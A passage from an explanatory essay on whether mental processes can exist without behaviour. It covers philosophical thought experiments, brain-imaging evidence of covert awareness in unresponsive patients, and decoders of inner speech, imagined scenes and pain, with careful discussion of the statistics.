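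Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker hold that a desire is a disposition to act, so they deny that the Weather Watchers have any desires. They add that a person who wants something cannot regard every possible act as useless for bringing it about. As Atheist Ethicist quotes it, this condition concerns what the creature *thinks* would help, so a Weather Watcher could meet it by thinking that a strong puff would move a cloud, even though it is unable to puff. To exclude the Weather Watchers, Döring and Eker have to rely on their original claim that desires are dispositions to act, which is the claim Strawson disputes.

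Milligan looks for desires of this kind in ordinary life. Suppose a man's close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is really water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants the theory to be true for his friend's sake. He can't do anything to make it true, and needn't feel frustrated by that. Milligan thinks this is a genuine desire without a disposition to act. It is a weaker case than the Weather Watchers, though, because the man would presumably smile if he heard that his friend was right.

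A defender of dispositions might say that the Weather Watchers *would* act if they had muscles. Milligan accepts a rule of Strawson's that blocks this move: the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning that thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would have a disposition to applaud at the opera, since it would applaud if someone assembled it into an opera lover. A paralysed person is different because, as Milligan says, they are already an agent, though an incapacitated one. This is also why Stout's comparison with a wrapped sugar cube fits the patient on the operating table better than it fits a Weather Watcher. (The comparison is cleaner if the Weather Watchers never moved when they were young, because otherwise someone could say that they too are incapacitated agents.)

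Atheist Ethicist accepts that such creatures could have desires but thinks we would never have reason to attribute desires to them. The post compares these desires to a force that never moves anything because an equal and opposite force always accompanies it. Such a force might exist, but physicists have no reason to believe in it. This argument is good if effects on behaviour are the only possible evidence, but less good if someone has examined a Weather Watcher's nervous system or knows how it came to be built.

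### Does a detached process count as mental?

A functionalist may accept that detached processes exist but deny that any of them are mental. The most direct reason is that mental states, by definition, help guide a creature's behaviour. Pain makes a creature protect an injury, and belief helps it get what it wants. On this view, a process that could never play such a role would not be a mental state.

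The usual answer is that a process can have the right causal role *inside* the system. The chess program's evaluations still determine its moves, whether or not anyone sees them, and they would guide behaviour if someone connected the program to a display. Strawson's rule suggests a limit on counting what a process would do if connected, since almost anything would guide behaviour if it were rebuilt enough. But the chess program needs only a cable to transmit results it already produces, whereas the heap of chemicals needs someone to supply all its organisation. It seems reasonable to count connections that transmit a process's results, but not those that create them.

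A harder objection is that a wholly detached process may have no definite content. Strawson describes a program that models the economy of Panama. With different labels on its charts, the same program might work equally well as a model of the wind around the Outer Hebrides, and he concludes that, considered just as a computation, it isn't intrinsically about either. Connections to the world would normally help to settle what the program is about, for example if it received its figures from a bank in Panama. A wholly detached process has no such connections, and its internal structure rules out many interpretations but may leave several.

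The Weather Watchers can't act, but the weather affects them, so a functionalist can say that one of their states is a belief about rain because rain normally causes it. The same is true of the unread statistics, but not of the chess program. One could say the program is about chess because its programmer wrote it to follow the rules of chess, but then its content would depend on the past. Strawson wouldn't accept that answer. He suggests that only experience has content of its own, and that everything else in the head is like a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet, which contains no music until someone plays it.

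Strawson's position supports Sloman and Chrisley less than his Weather Watchers example might suggest. He holds that only a being capable of experience can have any mental properties. By this standard the Weather Watchers have minds, and a chess program without experience has none, however good its outputs are. He says he is expounding this intuition, not arguing for it.

In their 2016 paper, Chrisley and Sloman propose that "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, refers to whatever virtual machine states cause and regulate our use of the word. They compare it with "gold", which has referred to the same stuff since ancient times, although people's theories of it have changed. People attached the word "gold" to the pieces they had found, but it also applies to gold that nobody will ever dig up. In the same way, "qualia" could apply to states of the same kind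 in a detached process, even though the process causes no talk. Researchers would first have to discover what kind of state the word refers to by studying systems that do talk about their experiences.

Owens builds on Ryle's inner dispositions to reach a view between behaviourism and Strawson's. On this view, a Weather Watcher who wants rain could be disposed to feel pleased when clouds appear and to picture the first drops, without being disposed to move. This seems closer to the ordinary idea of wanting rain than a list of movements or a diagram of causes. It gives no grounds for saying that the chess program wants anything, unless there is reason to believe that the program also feels pleased or disappointed.

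The best case for a mental process with no effect on behaviour is probably one that could affect behaviour until recently. Suppose a woman is worrying about her daughter when an accident cuts every pathway by which the worry could influence her body, now or later, and leaves the rest of her brain working as before. A functionalist who holds that every mental process must be able to affect behaviour has to say that she stopped worrying at that moment, although nothing changed in the part of her brain where the worrying was going on. That is very hard to believe. The example gives much less support to counting a process as mental if it could never affect behaviour, because nobody could point to an earlier time when it was clearly mental.

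## What has monitoring found in patients who cannot respond?

After a severe brain injury, some people regain a cycle of sleeping and waking but never do anything that looks deliberate. Doctors call this the vegetative state, and they used to assume that such patients were aware of nothing. Over the past twenty years, researchers have found that some of them can follow instructions, although only a brain recording shows it. Neurologists call this covert command following or cognitive motor dissociation. These patients are much easier to investigate than a Weather Watcher, because a researcher can ask them to think about something in particular.

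### Tennis and the house

The best-known early case is a 23-year-old woman whom Adrian Owen and his colleagues described in 2006. She had been in a traffic accident some months before and met the criteria for the vegetative state. While she was in a functional MRI scanner, the researchers asked her to imagine either playing tennis or walking around her house, each time for 30 seconds, until they told her to rest.

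When healthy people imagine playing tennis, activity rises in the supplementary motor area, which helps to coordinate movements. When they imagine walking around a house, it rises in other regions, including one that helps with navigation. The woman's brain activity rose in the same regions and lasted for the full 30 seconds. The researchers could not statistically distinguish her responses from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

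Putnam's scientists had no independent way of knowing when an X-worlder was in pain. Owen's team got round this problem by choosing when the mental process should happen. When researchers tell someone to imagine tennis, they can predict which region will become active, when it will start and when it will stop, and they can test the prediction repeatedly. The volunteers' scans can be used for calibration because the volunteers can confirm afterwards that they imagined playing tennis. A brief response to a voice would be much weaker evidence, because even an unconscious brain can respond to sound.

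In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and others used the same two tasks to ask questions. They tested 54 patients with severe brain injuries, and five could produce the right brain activity on request. One of the five then tried to answer six yes-or-no questions about his own life, imagining tennis for one answer and walking for the other. His scans showed the correct answer to five questions and no clear answer to the sixth. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five right.

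### Could the words alone have done it?

Critics of the 2006 study suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off the woman's brain activity automatically, without awareness. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words typically last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words. Her brain activity lasted until the researchers told her to rest and occurred in regions that people use for the two imagery tasks.

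One critic, Daniel Greenberg, proposed testing whether the words alone could produce the same pattern by using a sentence that gives no instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis". Owen's team played sentences of this kind to a healthy volunteer and found no sustained activity in any of the regions. This counts against the automatic explanation, but the team tested only one volunteer, and an injured brain might react to words differently from a healthy one.

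Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain argued that brain activity isn't sufficient evidence of a mental process unless someone has shown that the activity cannot occur without that process. Owen and colleagues replied that showing this would take an infinite number of experiments. They were right to reject the demand, since Putnam's point about reasonable alternatives applies here too. But they also said that automatic processes could not possibly explain the woman's responses, and evidence from one volunteer can't establish that.

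The responses to Monti's questions are better evidence against the critics. The patient heard the same cue, the word "answer", whichever reply he was giving, so the cue can't explain why one region became active after some questions and a different region after others. An automatic process would somehow have had to activate the region that matched the true answer.

According to The Psychologist, Lionel Naccache raised a different doubt. He asked why the woman didn't move if she was conscious, since her motor pathways seemed intact. Her injury may have affected her ability to start a movement, perhaps through damage that ordinary scans don't show. His doubt depends on the assumption that a conscious person with intact motor pathways would move, which nobody had established for patients with injuries like hers.

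### Tense muscles and chance results

Functional MRI is expensive, and some patients can't go into a scanner because they have metal implants or can't lie flat. In 2011, Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues tried EEG, which a researcher can bring to the bedside. They asked 16 patients in the vegetative state to imagine a movement each time they heard a tone, moving a hand in some blocks of trials and their toes in others. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to distinguish the two kinds of trial. The classifier appeared to do better than chance for three of the 16 patients.

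Cruse's team shared their data and software with Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, who reached a different conclusion. In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, they argue that the original statistics treated each trial as independent of the others. But the patients' recordings contained a lot of electrical noise from muscles, which changed from block to block. Suppose a patient's jaw was tense during a "hand" block and relaxed during the "toe" block next to it. The classifier could distinguish the trials by the jaw alone, and one coincidence would count as dozens of successes. In two of the three patients, accuracy fell to chance or below when the researchers tested the classifier on blocks that were further apart.

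Goldfine's group then used a test that treats each block as a single unit. With four hand blocks and four toe blocks, there are 70 ways to choose which four to label "hand". These form 35 pairs, because swapping the two labels throughout doesn't affect how well the classifier separates the blocks. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/35, or about 0.029. One patient's result reached this value, and the other two patients' results were no longer significant.

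Researchers who test 16 people also have to allow for luck, since about one in 20 will pass at the usual threshold even if the data are random. After a correction for this, none of the patients passed, while the healthy volunteers who had been positive still did. But the correction was bound to exclude the remaining patient, because the test cannot give a p-value below 0.029 with four blocks of each kind. A patient with this amount of data could not have been the only one to pass, however well they performed. The reanalysis removes the evidence that the three patients were following commands, but it doesn't show that they weren't, and Goldfine and colleagues didn't claim that it did.

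In a later study with a simpler task, *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2012), Cruse, Chennu and colleagues asked a patient with a 12-year history of vegetative diagnoses to try to move each hand, with rests in between. They reported EEG evidence that the patient was trying.

### The first days after an injury

Most early research concerned people who had been unresponsive for months or years. Jan Claassen and colleagues looked for covert command following in intensive care, where families and doctors may have to decide whether to continue life support. They recorded EEG from 104 patients with recent brain injuries who did not follow spoken commands. The patients heard instructions to "keep opening and closing" a hand and then to stop, according to NEJM Clinician. *Brain Activity in 'Unresponsive' Patients May Predict Recovery* (George, 2019) reports that a classifier distinguished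 the EEG responses to the two instructions in 16 patients, or 15%, a median of four days after the injury.

Automatic responses are again a concern, because the two commands use different words, "keep" and "stop". *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a 2024 review, explains that a patient counts as positive if the classifier finds a systematic difference between the responses to the two commands. An injured brain might conceivably respond differently to them without obeying either. Claassen himself warned, in an account from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, that researchers can mistake artefacts for brain activation if they design the test badly or apply the analysis incorrectly.

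The patients' later outcomes give some independent evidence. After a year, seven of the 16 patients who tested positive could manage on their own for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of the 84 others whom the researchers could follow up. If the positive results had been noise, they should not have predicted recovery. But a less damaged brain might both respond more normally to speech and recover more often, whether or not the patient was aware in the first week. The difference is therefore good evidence that the test measures something real about the brain, but weaker evidence that the patients were following instructions.

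Two recent studies used near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull and also works at the bedside. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025) reports activation in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers and eight of 23 unresponsive patients. Those eight had about three times the other patients' odds of visibly following commands within a week, but with so few patients, this could easily be due to chance. In *Detecting cognitive motor dissociation by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (2025), three of the seven patients who tested positive had a good outcome after six months, compared with one of the 32 others. This result is stronger, but it would change considerably if one or two of those three had done worse.

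### One patient in four

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of covert command following. Six centres in several countries tested 353 adults with functional MRI, EEG or both, and also examined them at the bedside with a standard scale. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) showed a response to commands on at least one of the brain tests.

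Of the 60 patients who were positive, 32 had shown some signs of awareness. They were among the 101 people in the study, out of 241, who were in what doctors call a "minimally conscious state minus". People in this state may follow a moving object with their eyes, for example, but don't obey commands or speak intelligibly. The other 140 patients were in a coma or vegetative state, and 28 of them, or one in five, were positive. *Can she hear me?* (2026), an article about experience and suffering in these patients, gives the figure for the vegetative state as up to one in four, which is a little too high for this study.

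The proportion also varied with the type of injury and the time since it occurred. Among patients without visible command following, 36% of those with traumatic injuries were positive, compared with 9% of those whose brains had lost oxygen, usually in a cardiac arrest. The proportion was 17% in the first four weeks after injury, close to Claassen's result, and 28% later on.

These percentages don't show how common covert command following is among unresponsive patients in general. According to the Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024), many participants joined because their families had heard about the research. The long-term patients had also survived their initial injuries and could reach a specialist centre. The six centres used different tasks and analyses, and the proportion of patients who tested positive ranged from 2% to 45%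 across centres.

More surprisingly, only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside were positive on a brain test. The tests failed to detect this ability in the other 69.

There are several likely reasons. The tasks require a person to understand an instruction, remember it and concentrate for minutes, which is harder than squeezing someone's hand once. The researchers also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, which produces more false negatives. Even among healthy volunteers, the centres' tests had detected only 70% to 100%. Brain-injured patients also have good and bad days. In *Detecting Brain Activity Following a Verbal Command in Patients* (2019), an eight-year-old girl in the vegetative state showed activation in motor regions in her second scan but not in her first.

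A patient may also fail one test and pass another. *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* (2014) describes a man who had no significant response on functional MRI but a clear one on EEG. Among Bodien's patients, the two methods agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Random noise would produce such weak agreement, but so would two tests that each miss most of the patients they are meant to detect. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because at the usual false-positive rate of one in 20 it would have produced about 16 positive results among the 241 patients, and there were 60.

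### How many could follow commands?

If the tests miss so many people who can follow commands, the true share among the unresponsive patients may be well above 25%. A simple calculation gives an estimate. Let *q* be the share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, *s* the probability that a test detects someone who can, and *f* the probability of a false positive in someone who can't. Then the share with a positive result, *r*, is:

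*r* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*

Rearranging this gives:

*q* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the Bodien study, *r* is 60/241, or 0.249, and *s*, estimated from the patients who visibly followed commands, is 43/112, or 0.384. The study doesn't report a false positive rate. If the rate is 5%, the estimate is 0.199/0.334, or about 60%.

On these figures, about 144 of the 241 patients could follow commands. The tests detected 55 of them and missed about 88, and five other patients tested positive by chance. A positive result would be right more than 90% of the time, but about half of the patients with a negative result could also follow commands.

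The 5% false-positive rate is uncertain. A patient who has both tests has two chances of a false positive, so their rate would be nearer 10%. With this change, the estimate is 50% for patients who had only functional MRI, 47% for those who had only EEG, and 74% for those who had both. The actual false-positive rate could also be higher than the nominal one, as it seems to have been in Cruse's study. If it were 20% for everyone, the overall estimate would fall to 27%.

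A bigger problem is the value of *s*. The calculation assumes that the tests are as good at detecting covert command followers as they are at detecting people who follow commands visibly. The estimate changes greatly if this is wrong, even with the false positive rate fixed at 5%:

| Share of covert followers the tests detect | Implied share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands |
|---|---|
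| 25% | almost 100% |
| 38% | 60% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 100% | 21% |

The estimate could be too low or too high. The tests detected 49% of the patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state, but only 34% of those who were still in it and could follow commands. If detection becomes harder as patients become less responsive, it should be harder still in people who show no response, and the true share would be above 60%. But some unresponsive patients may have injuries that mainly affect movement and leave their thinking almost intact. They might do as well on the tests as healthy volunteers, and better than a confused patient who can squeeze a hand. If most patients who follow commands covertly were like this, the true share would be nearer 20% or 30%.

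Researchers cannot use behaviour to measure how many covert followers the tests miss, because these patients give no outward sign that they can follow commands. More reliable tests would help, because a test that detected nearly every visible follower would be less likely to do much worse with covert ones. Some patients might also recover and say that they had understood the instructions, but many people remember little of the weeks after a brain injury.

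### What obeying an instruction shows

A patient who imagines tennis when asked, continues for 30 seconds and stops when told has understood some language and kept the instruction in mind. It is also hard to describe what they did without saying they meant to do it. The volunteer who only heard about a man playing tennis illustrates that the instruction alone doesn't force anyone to imagine it. If the patient can repeat the task, or use it to answer questions correctly, the evidence of intention is about as good as it usually is for an ordinary action.

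In Block's terms, this is strong evidence of access, because the patient is using what they heard to control what they do next. It is less direct evidence of experience. But healthy people follow instructions like these consciously, and the patient has a damaged version of the same kind of brain, so the reasonable conclusion is that the patient has experiences too, at least while doing the task. A determined sceptic could say that the patient does the task without any experience, just as Block thinks people with blindsight process visual information without experiencing it. However, people with blindsight don't spontaneously use what they deny seeing in a plan that lasts several minutes.

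Most questions about what these patients experience remain open. A scan that shows someone imagining tennis doesn't show whether they are in pain, frightened or bored, or how much of the day they are aware. Patients could tell us some of this by answering yes-or-no questions, but very few have managed to. Researchers are working on decoders that turn brain activity into speech, which might allow much fuller answers.

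The method works only with people who can understand an instruction and are willing to follow it. Someone who has lost their language might have vivid experiences and still fail every test described here. Measures of the complexity of brain activity require no task and might identify some of these people, but they give no evidence of understanding. An X-worlder would also fail the tests, because they would ignore the instruction and think about something else.

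### When the result is wrong

Bodien and colleagues note that some national and international guidelines support using functional MRI and EEG to detect covert command following, while others recommend more research before hospitals use them routinely. The Harvard Gazette reported that in 2024 no professional guideline specified how to assess covert command following, and most centres couldn't offer the tests. The University of Cambridge, which took part in the Bodien study, reported that the team wanted a British research network and easier methods.

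If a test misses a patient who is aware, doctors and relatives may talk as though the patient weren't there, and nobody will try to communicate with them. Staff may not think to treat their pain. In the worst case, doctors may withdraw life support from someone who could have recovered, partly because they believe the patient is unaware and so can't benefit from it. A negative result should therefore count for very little in that decision, especially when the same tests miss most patients who can follow commands at the bedside.

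A false positive can also do serious harm. A family may spend years trying to reach someone who cannot hear them, or insist on treatment the patient had said they would never want. If doctors then ask the patient questions, they may mistake noise for answers. Goldfine and colleagues point out that when a classifier fails in a device for controlling a computer, the user notices and the device merely works less well. A patient who cannot respond has no way to correct the mistake.

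Even when a scan correctly detects awareness, deciding whether to keep the patient alive may be no easier. The result may lead a family to keep alive someone who is aware and would rather die. Asking the patient during a scan would yield only a few yes-or-no answers, one of which might be wrong, and these are a poor basis for ending a life or for prolonging one against the person's will.

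## Can unspoken thoughts and pains be read from the brain?

When a brain scan shows that a patient is imagining playing tennis on request, researchers can infer that the patient understood the request, but not what else the patient is thinking. To find out more, they train decoders, statistical models that predict mental content from recorded brain activity. Decoders can now detect some silently spoken words, some remembered scenes and, in the laboratory, pain from heat applied to the forearm. They work much less well on spontaneous thoughts and on pain that arises without an experimental stimulus.

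### What one active region shows

The simplest way to interpret a scan is to see which region is active and recall what that region usually does. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. For example, researchers found activity in the striatum of people punishing cheats in an economic game. Because rewards usually activate the striatum, they inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. But other things may activate the striatum too, so the inference could be wrong.

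In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain that people often associate with language, indicates that a person is processing language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons and found activity there in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19.1%) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8.5%).

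Bayes' rule turns these figures into the probability that someone is using language, given activity in the area. If *L* stands for language and *A* for activity:

*P*(*L* given *A*) = *P*(*A* given *L*) × *P*(*L*) / [*P*(*A* given *L*) × *P*(*L*) + *P*(*A* given not *L*) × *P*(not *L*)]

Suppose the probability of language processing was 0.50 before the scan. The rule then gives 0.191 × 0.50 / (0.191 × 0.50 + 0.085 × 0.50), or about 0.69. The activity multiplies the odds by about 2.3, and by a common convention a factor below 3 is weak evidence.

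The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. Activity in Broca's area raises a starting probability of 0.10 only to 0.20. A lack of activity is even less informative. It lowers a starting probability of 0.50 to 0.47, because four in five of the language experiments found no activity in the area.

A more precise location makes the inference stronger. Poldrack's figures are for a cube 20 mm wide, and with a 4 mm cube the odds rise by a factor of 4.5. He also warned that the database sorted experiments into very broad categories. Some participants in the "non-language" experiments may have been talking to themselves, which would make Broca's area look less specific to language than it is.

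### How a decoder works

A decoder uses a whole pattern of brain activity instead of a single region. To train one, researchers record a person's brain many times when they already know what the person is seeing, thinking or feeling, for example because they showed the person a picture, told them what to imagine, or asked them afterwards what they experienced. The simplest kind of decoder gives a weight to each measurement, such as the activity in one small block of an fMRI scan, and its prediction is the weighted sum. A program adjusts the weights until the predictions match the known contents as closely as possible.

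A close match on the training recordings is weak evidence that a decoder works. A scan may contain 50,000 blocks and an experiment only 2,000 recordings, so the decoder has enough weights to match even random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore test it on recordings not used in training and compare its accuracy with chance. If there are seven equally common words to choose from, chance is one in seven, or 14.3%. The test recordings also need to be independent of the training ones, as Goldfine's group argued about the EEG study of vegetative patients.

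Bayes' rule still applies to a decoder's output, but that output is usually much better evidence than activity in Broca's area. Patterns of activity are more specific than regions, and researchers can measure how often the decoder is wrong. However, they can measure this only for the alternatives they tested. A decoder that chooses among seven words will output one of them even if the person is thinking of something else.

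### Scenes and dreams

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained decoders to describe what people were watching. Six people each spent about 17 hours on the experiments. They watched or remembered short silent videos while an fMRI scanner recorded their brain activity. Online workers had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model had converted the captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The decoders predicted these numbers from brain activity.

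A second program turned the predicted numbers into English. It started from a meaningless placeholder and changed or added words over 100 rounds, keeping the versions whose numbers were closest to the prediction. Horikawa tested the method on 72 videos that the decoders hadn't been trained on, and compared each description with captions for 100 videos. The description best matched the correct video's captions about half the time, compared with 1% by chance.

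The same decoders also worked on memories without new training. The participants practised matching each of the 72 videos with a short written description. They then read a description, closed their eyes and replayed the video in their imagination. For the best participants, the method picked the right video from 100 candidates nearly 40% of the time.

The decoders may have been picking up the description that participants had just read. Horikawa tested this by applying them to the reading period, where accuracy was lower for every participant and close to chance for most. Leaving out the brain's language areas reduced accuracy only slightly. Both results suggest the decoders were mainly responding to the imagined scene, though fMRI is too slow to separate reading from imagining completely.

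Identifying a video is much easier than reading a mind in detail. A description that mentions a dog and a beach may be enough to pick the right video out of 100, even if everything else in it is wrong. Horikawa did find that scrambling the word order made the descriptions less accurate, so they contained some information about who was doing what. But the videos mostly showed typical scenes, and it is unclear whether the description would be right if someone imagined a man biting a dog, or would instead say that a dog bit a man. The caption writers also described only what was visible, so a participant who remembered a beach with dread would probably get a description of only the beach. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of mental content".

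A 2013 study shows how such methods depend on the person in the scanner. Horikawa and colleagues in Kyoto repeatedly woke three people as they were falling asleep and asked what they had been seeing. Using decoders trained on the same people's brain activity while they looked at pictures, the researchers could identify which of two kinds of object had appeared in a dream with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. They could measure that accuracy only by relying on what the dreamers told them.

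In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues in Texas trained a decoder for each of three people, using fMRI recordings made while that person listened to about 16 hours of speech. The decoders could reconstruct the gist of stories the participants heard and some of the meaning of stories they silently told themselves. They did badly when trained on another person's recordings, and participants could defeat them by doing something else in their heads, such as naming animals.

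Researchers can also decode individual words from recordings made outside the head, at least when people are reading or hearing those words. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used EEG and a related magnetic method, MEG, to record 723 people as they read or listened. Accuracy kept improving as the researchers added data. This is promising for people who cannot have surgery, but the study didn't test words that people were only thinking.

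### Inner speech

The best results for silent speech come from electrodes inside the brain. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people who could not speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease or a stroke. One of them could move only his eyes. Surgeons had placed small grids of electrodes in brain areas that control movement, including movement of the mouth and face, so that they could communicate by trying to speak.

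The researchers first compared attempted speech with imagined speech, using seven short words. In one participant, a decoder identified the word 97.9% of the time when she tried to say it and 72.6% when she imagined how saying it would feel. Imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted words, but weaker. In a related fMRI study, *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) asked eight people to repeat syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech motor areas when the inner speech was "louder".

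Kunz's team then decoded whole sentences as the participants imagined them. They measured the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates for three participants were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%. A sentence is often understandable with every fourth word wrong, but usually not with every second word wrong.

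In these tests, the participants were trying to be understood. To find out whether the electrodes also picked up speech that nobody had asked for, the researchers gave one woman a memory task. She saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, remembered them briefly, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody told her to use words, but the researchers could decode all three directions from the speech area with better-than-chance accuracy.

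The directions were no longer decodable when she had to remember only one arrow or copy a line drawing with three strokes. Her hand made similar movements in these tasks, so planning the hand movement probably doesn't explain the earlier result. The speech area carried more information about the arrows when the researchers asked her to remember them as words rather than as a picture. In a second participant, the effect was weaker and appeared only while she was moving.

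Two participants, one of whom had also done the arrow task, counted coloured shapes in a grid, again without being told to use inner speech. The researchers allowed the decoder to output only number words, so the presence of numbers in its output was not evidence of counting. However, the numbers tended to rise as the participant counted, even though the decoder chose each one without regard to the ones before it. They didn't rise when the researchers ran the same analysis on ordinary imagined sentences.

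Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, for instance, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues decided not to publish the occasional plausible phrases because they couldn't tell whether these matched what the participants had been thinking. I think they were right, since a decoder that outputs enough English will produce a plausible phrase by chance.

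Researchers can collect reports of unprompted thoughts. *Inner experience in the scanner* combined fMRI with descriptive experience sampling, in which a participant describes what she was experiencing at particular moments. Such reports could help researchers train and test decoders on spontaneous thought. They would need a great many, though, and each interruption yields only one example, which the participant must be willing and able to describe.

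Kunz's team also tested two ways to protect a user's privacy. One was to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, so that it would respond only when the user tried to talk. This worked on recorded data, partly because attempted and imagined speech differ in a signal that seems to reflect the intention to move, but the team hadn't yet tried it in live use. The other was a password: the system decoded inner speech only after the user had silently said a keyword. In tests with one participant, it correctly judged whether the keyword had been said 98.75% of the time. Both methods guard against accidental decoding but offer little protection against someone who controls the equipment and can retrain the decoder or remove the password.

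### A signature for pain

A person can have a pain without putting it into words, so a speech decoder might miss it. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, looked for a pattern of brain activity that tracks pain itself. They applied heat to the forearms of 20 healthy people, asked how much it hurt, and trained a model to predict the ratings from fMRI. The model, called the neurologic pain signature, is a set of weights for different parts of the brain. To use it on a new scan, a researcher multiplies the activity in each part by its weight and adds up the results. A higher total predicts more pain.

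Wager's team tested the signature in four studies with 114 people altogether. They counted a number above a chosen threshold as pain:

| Conditions compared | Painful conditions above the threshold | Other conditions below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: painful heat and warmth | 95% | 95% |
| Study 2: painful heat and warmth | 93% | 93% |
| Study 3: painful heat and warmth | 85% | 78% |
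| Study 3: painful heat and a photograph of an ex-partner | 85% | 73% |

The participants had recently gone through a painful break-up, and their distress at the photographs activated many of the same brain regions as heat. The signature still distinguished this distress from heat pain fairly well because the patterns within those regions differed. In the fourth study, an opioid painkiller reduced the signature's response by 53%, whether or not participants knew they were receiving it.

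The third study is probably the best guide to how the test would perform on a new person, because the researchers kept the threshold from the first study. In the first two studies, they chose the threshold that best suited each study's own data. In the third, the brain response to painful heat exceeded the threshold 85% of the time and the response to warmth 22% of the time, so a response above the threshold multiplies the odds of pain by about 3.9. This raises the probability of pain from 0.50 to 0.79, or from 0.10 to 0.30, depending on how likely pain was before the scan. The inference is stronger than the one from Broca's area, but not by much.

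The signature did better when the researchers used it to tell which of two scans of the same person showed more pain. In the third study, it distinguished painful heat from warmth 93% of the time. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports 87% to 100% for similar tests with pain or discomfort in the gullet, stomach and rectum. But this test requires a scan from a time when the person was in less pain, and nobody knows when that was if the pain is hidden. If an X-worlder had the same headache during both scans, comparing them would not reveal it.

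### Why it can't expose a hidden pain

Some things that aren't painful also raise the signature's response. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* (Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, 2021) applied it to scans of 59 healthy people who had breathed against a resistance that made them breathless. The response rose both when they were breathless and when they expected to be. It also rose in the 40 who tapped their fingers against their thumb as a separate task. A raised response is therefore not enough to show that someone is in pain, and a person could presumably fake one by tapping their fingers. The experiments included no painful condition, so pain might still produce a larger response than any of the conditions tested.

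The signature can also miss changes in what a person feels. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) note in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* that placebos reduce pain, but according to Harrison and colleagues, most placebo treatments have little influence on the signature. They conclude that it measures processes linked to pain rather than pain itself, which is a subjective experience. However, *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that the signature follows people's pain ratings more closely than it follows the stimulus, and responds more strongly when the same heat hurts more. The signature most likely captures one important contribution to pain and misses others.

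The neurologic pain signature is also better at tracking changes in one person's pain than at comparing pain between people. Xiaochun Han and colleagues combined eight studies with 295 people in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature* (2022). The signature had a very large effect size for predicting changes in one person's pain (1.45) but only a medium one for predicting which people reported more pain than others (0.49). Repeated measurements on the same day gave consistent results, so unreliable measurement doesn't explain the difference. People's brains may respond differently to the same pain, or people may use the rating scale differently, so that one person's "7" is another's "4". Researchers can't easily tell from a scan which explanation is right.

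Results from other methods are mixed. In 2026, *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* reported good evidence that EEG follows changes in pain within a person, but found that the relationship varied from one person to another. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*. They analysed fMRI from 1,046 people and found correlations between brain responses and pain sensitivity that held up across several kinds of painful stimulus. The large sample is a reason to think that differences in sensitivity are partly visible in the brain, but the correlations may still be of little use for judging any one person's sensitivity.

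Averaging makes the readings more accurate, but it is hard to do when the pain is hidden. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* combined the pain signature with a second one. Together they explained 25.7% of the variation in pain ratings for single trials, and 89.4% when the researchers averaged over 25 trials with similar ratings. Researchers can group trials in an experiment because they know the ratings or the temperature of the stimulus. An observer of an X-worlder would know neither, and could only average over a period and hope that the pain had stayed the same.

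Pain that lasts for months may also look different in the brain from ten seconds of heat. *Exploring electroencephalographic chronic pain biomarkers* examined EEG from 614 people with chronic pain. Links between brain activity and pain intensity that appeared in one part of the data often failed to replicate in another, although some clear associations emerged when the researchers combined all the data. Wager and colleagues said from the start that their signature was not validated for clinical pain, and that signatures of this kind could never rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain.

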